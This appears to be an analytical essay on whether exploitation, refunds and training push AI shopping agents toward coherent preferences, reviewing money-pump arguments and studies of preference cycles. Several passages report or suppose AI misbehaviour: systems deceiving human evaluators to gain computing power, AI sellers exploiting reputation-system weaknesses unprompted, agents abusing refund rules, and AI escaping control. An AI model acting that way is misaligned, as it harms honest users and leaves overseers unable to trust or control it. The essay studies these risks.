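An agent that works against itself wastes money, but also time and computing power, which banks don't refund. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an assistant that offers to pay $5 a week for a gym membership. It upgrades to a $7 membership to get morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it could have had for $5. Nobody deceived the assistant, and it got what it agreed to each time.

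The AI researcher Rohin Shah had objected that any behaviour fits some utility function. On that view, the assistant may simply have wanted this sequence of deals. Grace replied that the causes of the behaviour matter too. A couple sitting in a parked car may be enjoying themselves or unable to agree on where to go. The two cases look the same from outside, but the couple who disagree have a reason to settle it and drive off. Similarly, an assistant that wants its user to have money has a reason to stop giving that money away, and so do its makers.

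However, the makers' incentive doesn't always favour coherence. In another of Grace's examples, a user won't pay $13 for a red ball, but their AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The user will want the AI's preferences changed even if they are coherent. Makers and users want an agent whose preferences match the user's, and if the user's preferences are incoherent, a perfect match would be incoherent too.

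Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these forces are. She points out that they haven't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

Training pushes AI models toward coherence more directly. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model that keeps undoing its own work completes fewer of them. *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky's example of a series of swaps that turns five apples into four, and training would tend to remove that kind of behavior. The essay argues that the pressure is weaker when models are trained on their own than when they are among coherent agents trying to exploit them, but that it would still add up with enough training.

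Coherence also takes time, and a comment on the essay estimates when it is worth that time. One agent never missteps and takes one unit of time per step. Its rival takes only 0.99 units but missteps 1% of the time, and a single misstep loses the race. The faster agent's chance of winning over n steps is therefore 0.99ⁿ, which stays above 50% for up to 68 steps but falls to about 5% for 300 steps and less than 1% for 500. The coherent agent is thus more likely to win on longer tasks.

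This calculation assumes that a single misstep makes the whole task fail. If the faster agent can notice a misstep and repeat the step, it takes an average of 0.99/0.99 = 1 unit per successful step, the same as its rival, however long the task is. A right to cancel makes some purchases reversible in this way, but it can't recover the two hours an agent spends building software around a design it then abandons.

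### Whether models are becoming more coherent

If training rewards coherence, larger and better-trained models should show more of it, whoever pays for their losses. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports evidence of this. The researchers had language models choose between pairs of outcomes, then sampled sets of three and looked for circular preferences. A model choosing at random would show them in a quarter of the sets. The rate fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% in the largest. A utility function fitted to each model's choices also predicted those choices more accurately for larger models than for smaller ones.

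If this trend is real, ordinary training produced it, without anyone pumping money out of the models. But even a low rate of cycles can leave many to exploit. The study's 510 outcomes form about 22 million sets of three, so a rate of 0.1% would mean about 22,000 cycles.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar dispute the finding in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took 100 outcomes from the same list and had an AI model write versions of each with more or less of whatever made it worth choosing, giving seven versions per outcome. For example, versions of an outcome about protecting a forest might range from saving a few trees to saving the whole forest. Each model they tested then chose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. A fully coherent model should pass almost every time.

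| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average across all 16 configurations tested was 59.5%. Model size made no consistent difference, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Reasoning, or working through the question in text before answering, made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent but GLM-4.5 less coherent.

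When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. A model could therefore prefer improved A to original A, original A to B, and B to improved A, and this cycle is enough for a money pump.

The test is strict because one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. A curve that never dips still fitted the models' choices closely, so they did well by a more forgiving measure. The test can also be too generous, because a model that makes the same choice for every version never shows a dip. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from one version to the next, so its high score may partly reflect indifference to the improvements.

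Coherence also varied by topic. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of comparisons about life and species but only 38% of those about personal freedom. With reasoning, they passed 89% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, more training on the same text may not remove the contradictions.

Shopping agents need another kind of consistency, because they have to put prices on things. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotels. They also asked how much one offer's price would have to change to make it exactly as good as another. The two kinds of answer should agree, but they differed substantially, and averaging over repeated questions didn't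 remove the differences.

For example, a model might estimate that a user would pay $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another, a difference of $50. Asked to compare the rooms directly, it might estimate that the better room is worth $80 more. If an agent acted on both estimates, a trader could charge it almost $80 to swap the cheaper room for the better one, then buy the better room back for about $200 and sell it the cheaper one for about $150. The agent would have its original room again and be nearly $30 poorer. Lichtenstein's student made much the same mistake when he preferred one bet but put a higher price on the other.

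*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) concerns a different problem, which is how models fail when they make mistakes. The researchers split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to make the same mistake each time, and variance is a tendency to make different ones. One study defines "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. In its tests, this share rose the longer models spent reasoning and acting. In a simplified simulation, variance became the main source of error as models grew.

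A larger share of error from variance doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become less consistent. Suppose an old model's error of 0.20 consists of 0.16 from bias and 0.04 from variance, and a new model's error of 0.04 consists of 0.01 from bias and 0.03 from variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 20% to 75%, but variance has fallen from 0.04 to 0.03. The measure also misses circular preferences, because a model that gives the same circular answers every time has no variance, even though it is easy to exploit with a money pump.

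A single ranking describes large models' choices fairly well, but researchers keep finding exceptions when they use stricter tests. The two studies of preferences described at the start are consistent with this. The claim that coherence rises steadily with size looks weaker than it did in 2025. None of these studies tested whether the contradictions cost anyone money, and developers have since released stronger models.

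Developers may also train for coherence directly. Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is hard to trust an agent whose choices in one situation are a poor guide to its choices in another, and they want to use their test as a training signal. Customers who want a predictable agent give developers a reason to train for coherence even if every loss is refunded.

### Natural selection or domestication

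So far, people have decided which models survive. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will gradually take away this control. Natural selection needs individuals that vary, traits that affect how well they survive and spread, and a way to pass those traits on, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. He predicts that companies and governments will hand over more decisions to whichever systems help them beat their rivals, and that those systems will be deceptive, power-seeking and selfish, meaning that they put their own survival and spread first.

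If that happened, AI systems would hold and lose their own resources, much like the traders in the market selection theorems. Exploitation could then eliminate the incoherent systems even if no developer noticed the problem.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks's three conditions also describe dog breeding, which has produced many gentle and obedient animals. Natural selection favours selfishness when no one directs it, but breeders choose which animals reproduce, and AI developers choose which models to copy, sell and retire. They therefore think domestication is the better comparison.

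They add that fierce competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for failures. The settlements that followed the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Liability law helps determine which products survive, so consumer protection is part of how people domesticate AI.

Boudry and Friederich accept several limits to the comparison. People have also bred dogs to fight. AI has far more uses than an aircraft, so regulators will find it harder to list everything that can go wrong, and developers don't fully understand how their models work. An AI system could also "go feral" by copying itself without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree that the result would be dangerous if such systems competed for many generations.

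Domestication more accurately describes the AI models that companies sell today, but breeders can select only for traits they can observe. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage gets. In this model, if deceiving human evaluators gets a system more computing power than its abilities alone would, selection favours both ability and deception.

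Suppose evaluators allocate computing power in proportion to a score, and each system produces successors like itself. An honest system earns 8 points for its work, while a deceptive one earns 9: 6 for its work and 3 for making the work look better than it is. The ratio of the deceptive line's computing power to the honest line's then grows by a factor of 9/8 each generation. If the two lines start with equal computing power, the deceptive line has more than three times as much after ten generations.

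Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. For a shopping agent, one such test could be the money left in the user's account, but if a bank has refunded the agent's mistakes, the balance will look the same as if it had made none. A developer that wants to select against exploitable agents therefore has to count losses before refunds.

### How far protection weakens the pressure

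In the example of the million users, refunds reduced the developer's cost from $500,000 to nothing. This weakened the pressure on the developer, but that pressure was already small because most users hadn't noticed their losses. Similarly, Anthropic found that employees couldn't tell that a weaker agent had got them worse deals. Refunds collect millions of small losses in one place, so they can create more pressure than they remove, as long as the payment firm tells the developer about the losses or charges the developer for them.

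Protection also changes which abilities are useful. An agent that keeps receipts, remembers return deadlines and argues its case well to a bank will recover more of each loss than one that doesn't. To cancel the three swaps in a money pump, an agent has to recognise them as one loss, which the job candidate failed to do. An agent that recognises this is already judging its choices as a whole, so in this case protection rewards something close to coherence.

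Agents could use the same skills to abuse the rules. A buyer's agent could order three printers planning to return two, or falsely report that a parcel never arrived. Lei and colleagues found that AI sellers tended to exploit the weaknesses of a reputation system that were hardest to detect, without being told to. If buyers' agents treated refund rules the same way, sellers would raise prices or contest more claims, which would hurt honest users.

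Many trades are unprotected. Consumer law doesn't cover an agent that buys for a company, and Britain's refund rule excludes international payments. In the earlier model, an agent loses 2% of its wealth a year and gets back 90% of that, so the retained loss is 0.2%. If a tenth of the losses fall outside the protected market, the retained loss rises to 0.38%, almost double. Exploiters can also move to where the rules don't apply, as may have happened with international scams in Britain. Pressure from exploitation is likely to be strongest in these unprotected markets. If a developer corrects an agent for losses there, the agent will carry the same corrections into protected markets.

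A very capable AI might not depend on courts and banks. It could check a contract for traps more thoroughly than a regulator would, or refuse to trade until the other side had paid a deposit. Protection would then make little difference to its losses. It might also change its own preferences, as Omohundro expected of self-improving systems. Boudry and Friederich think that such a system would plan its own development instead of leaving it to chance. It is less clear that it would choose to become coherent, because Bales showed that an AI with circular preferences can have reasons not to create a consistent successor. If a system escaped human control and preyed on other agents, its victims would have nobody to claim a refund from, so they would again face the full pressure to become coherent.

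### Resisting tricks without coherent goals

An agent can stop losing money without its preferences becoming any more consistent. Suppose the job candidate refuses to pay for any contract they have already given up. They pay $20 to swap A for C and $20 to swap C for B, then refuse to pay to get A back. They have lost $40 and hold a contract they like less than the one they started with. The dean can't repeat the cycle, but the candidate's preferences are still circular.

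Training a shopping agent to ignore hidden instructions would make it harder to rob but would not change its preferences. A fall in an agent's losses is therefore weak evidence that it has become more coherent.

Grace argues that becoming more coherent would probably also make an agent more goal-directed, meaning that it would push more consistently toward particular outcomes. A company that rotates between three chief executives with different aims wastes much of its effort, and would get further with a single aim. Spending limits and blocked sellers don't make an agent more goal-directed, and they are often cheaper than making it more coherent. A developer that has to pay for its agent's losses may therefore reduce them a great deal without making the agent's goals more consistent.
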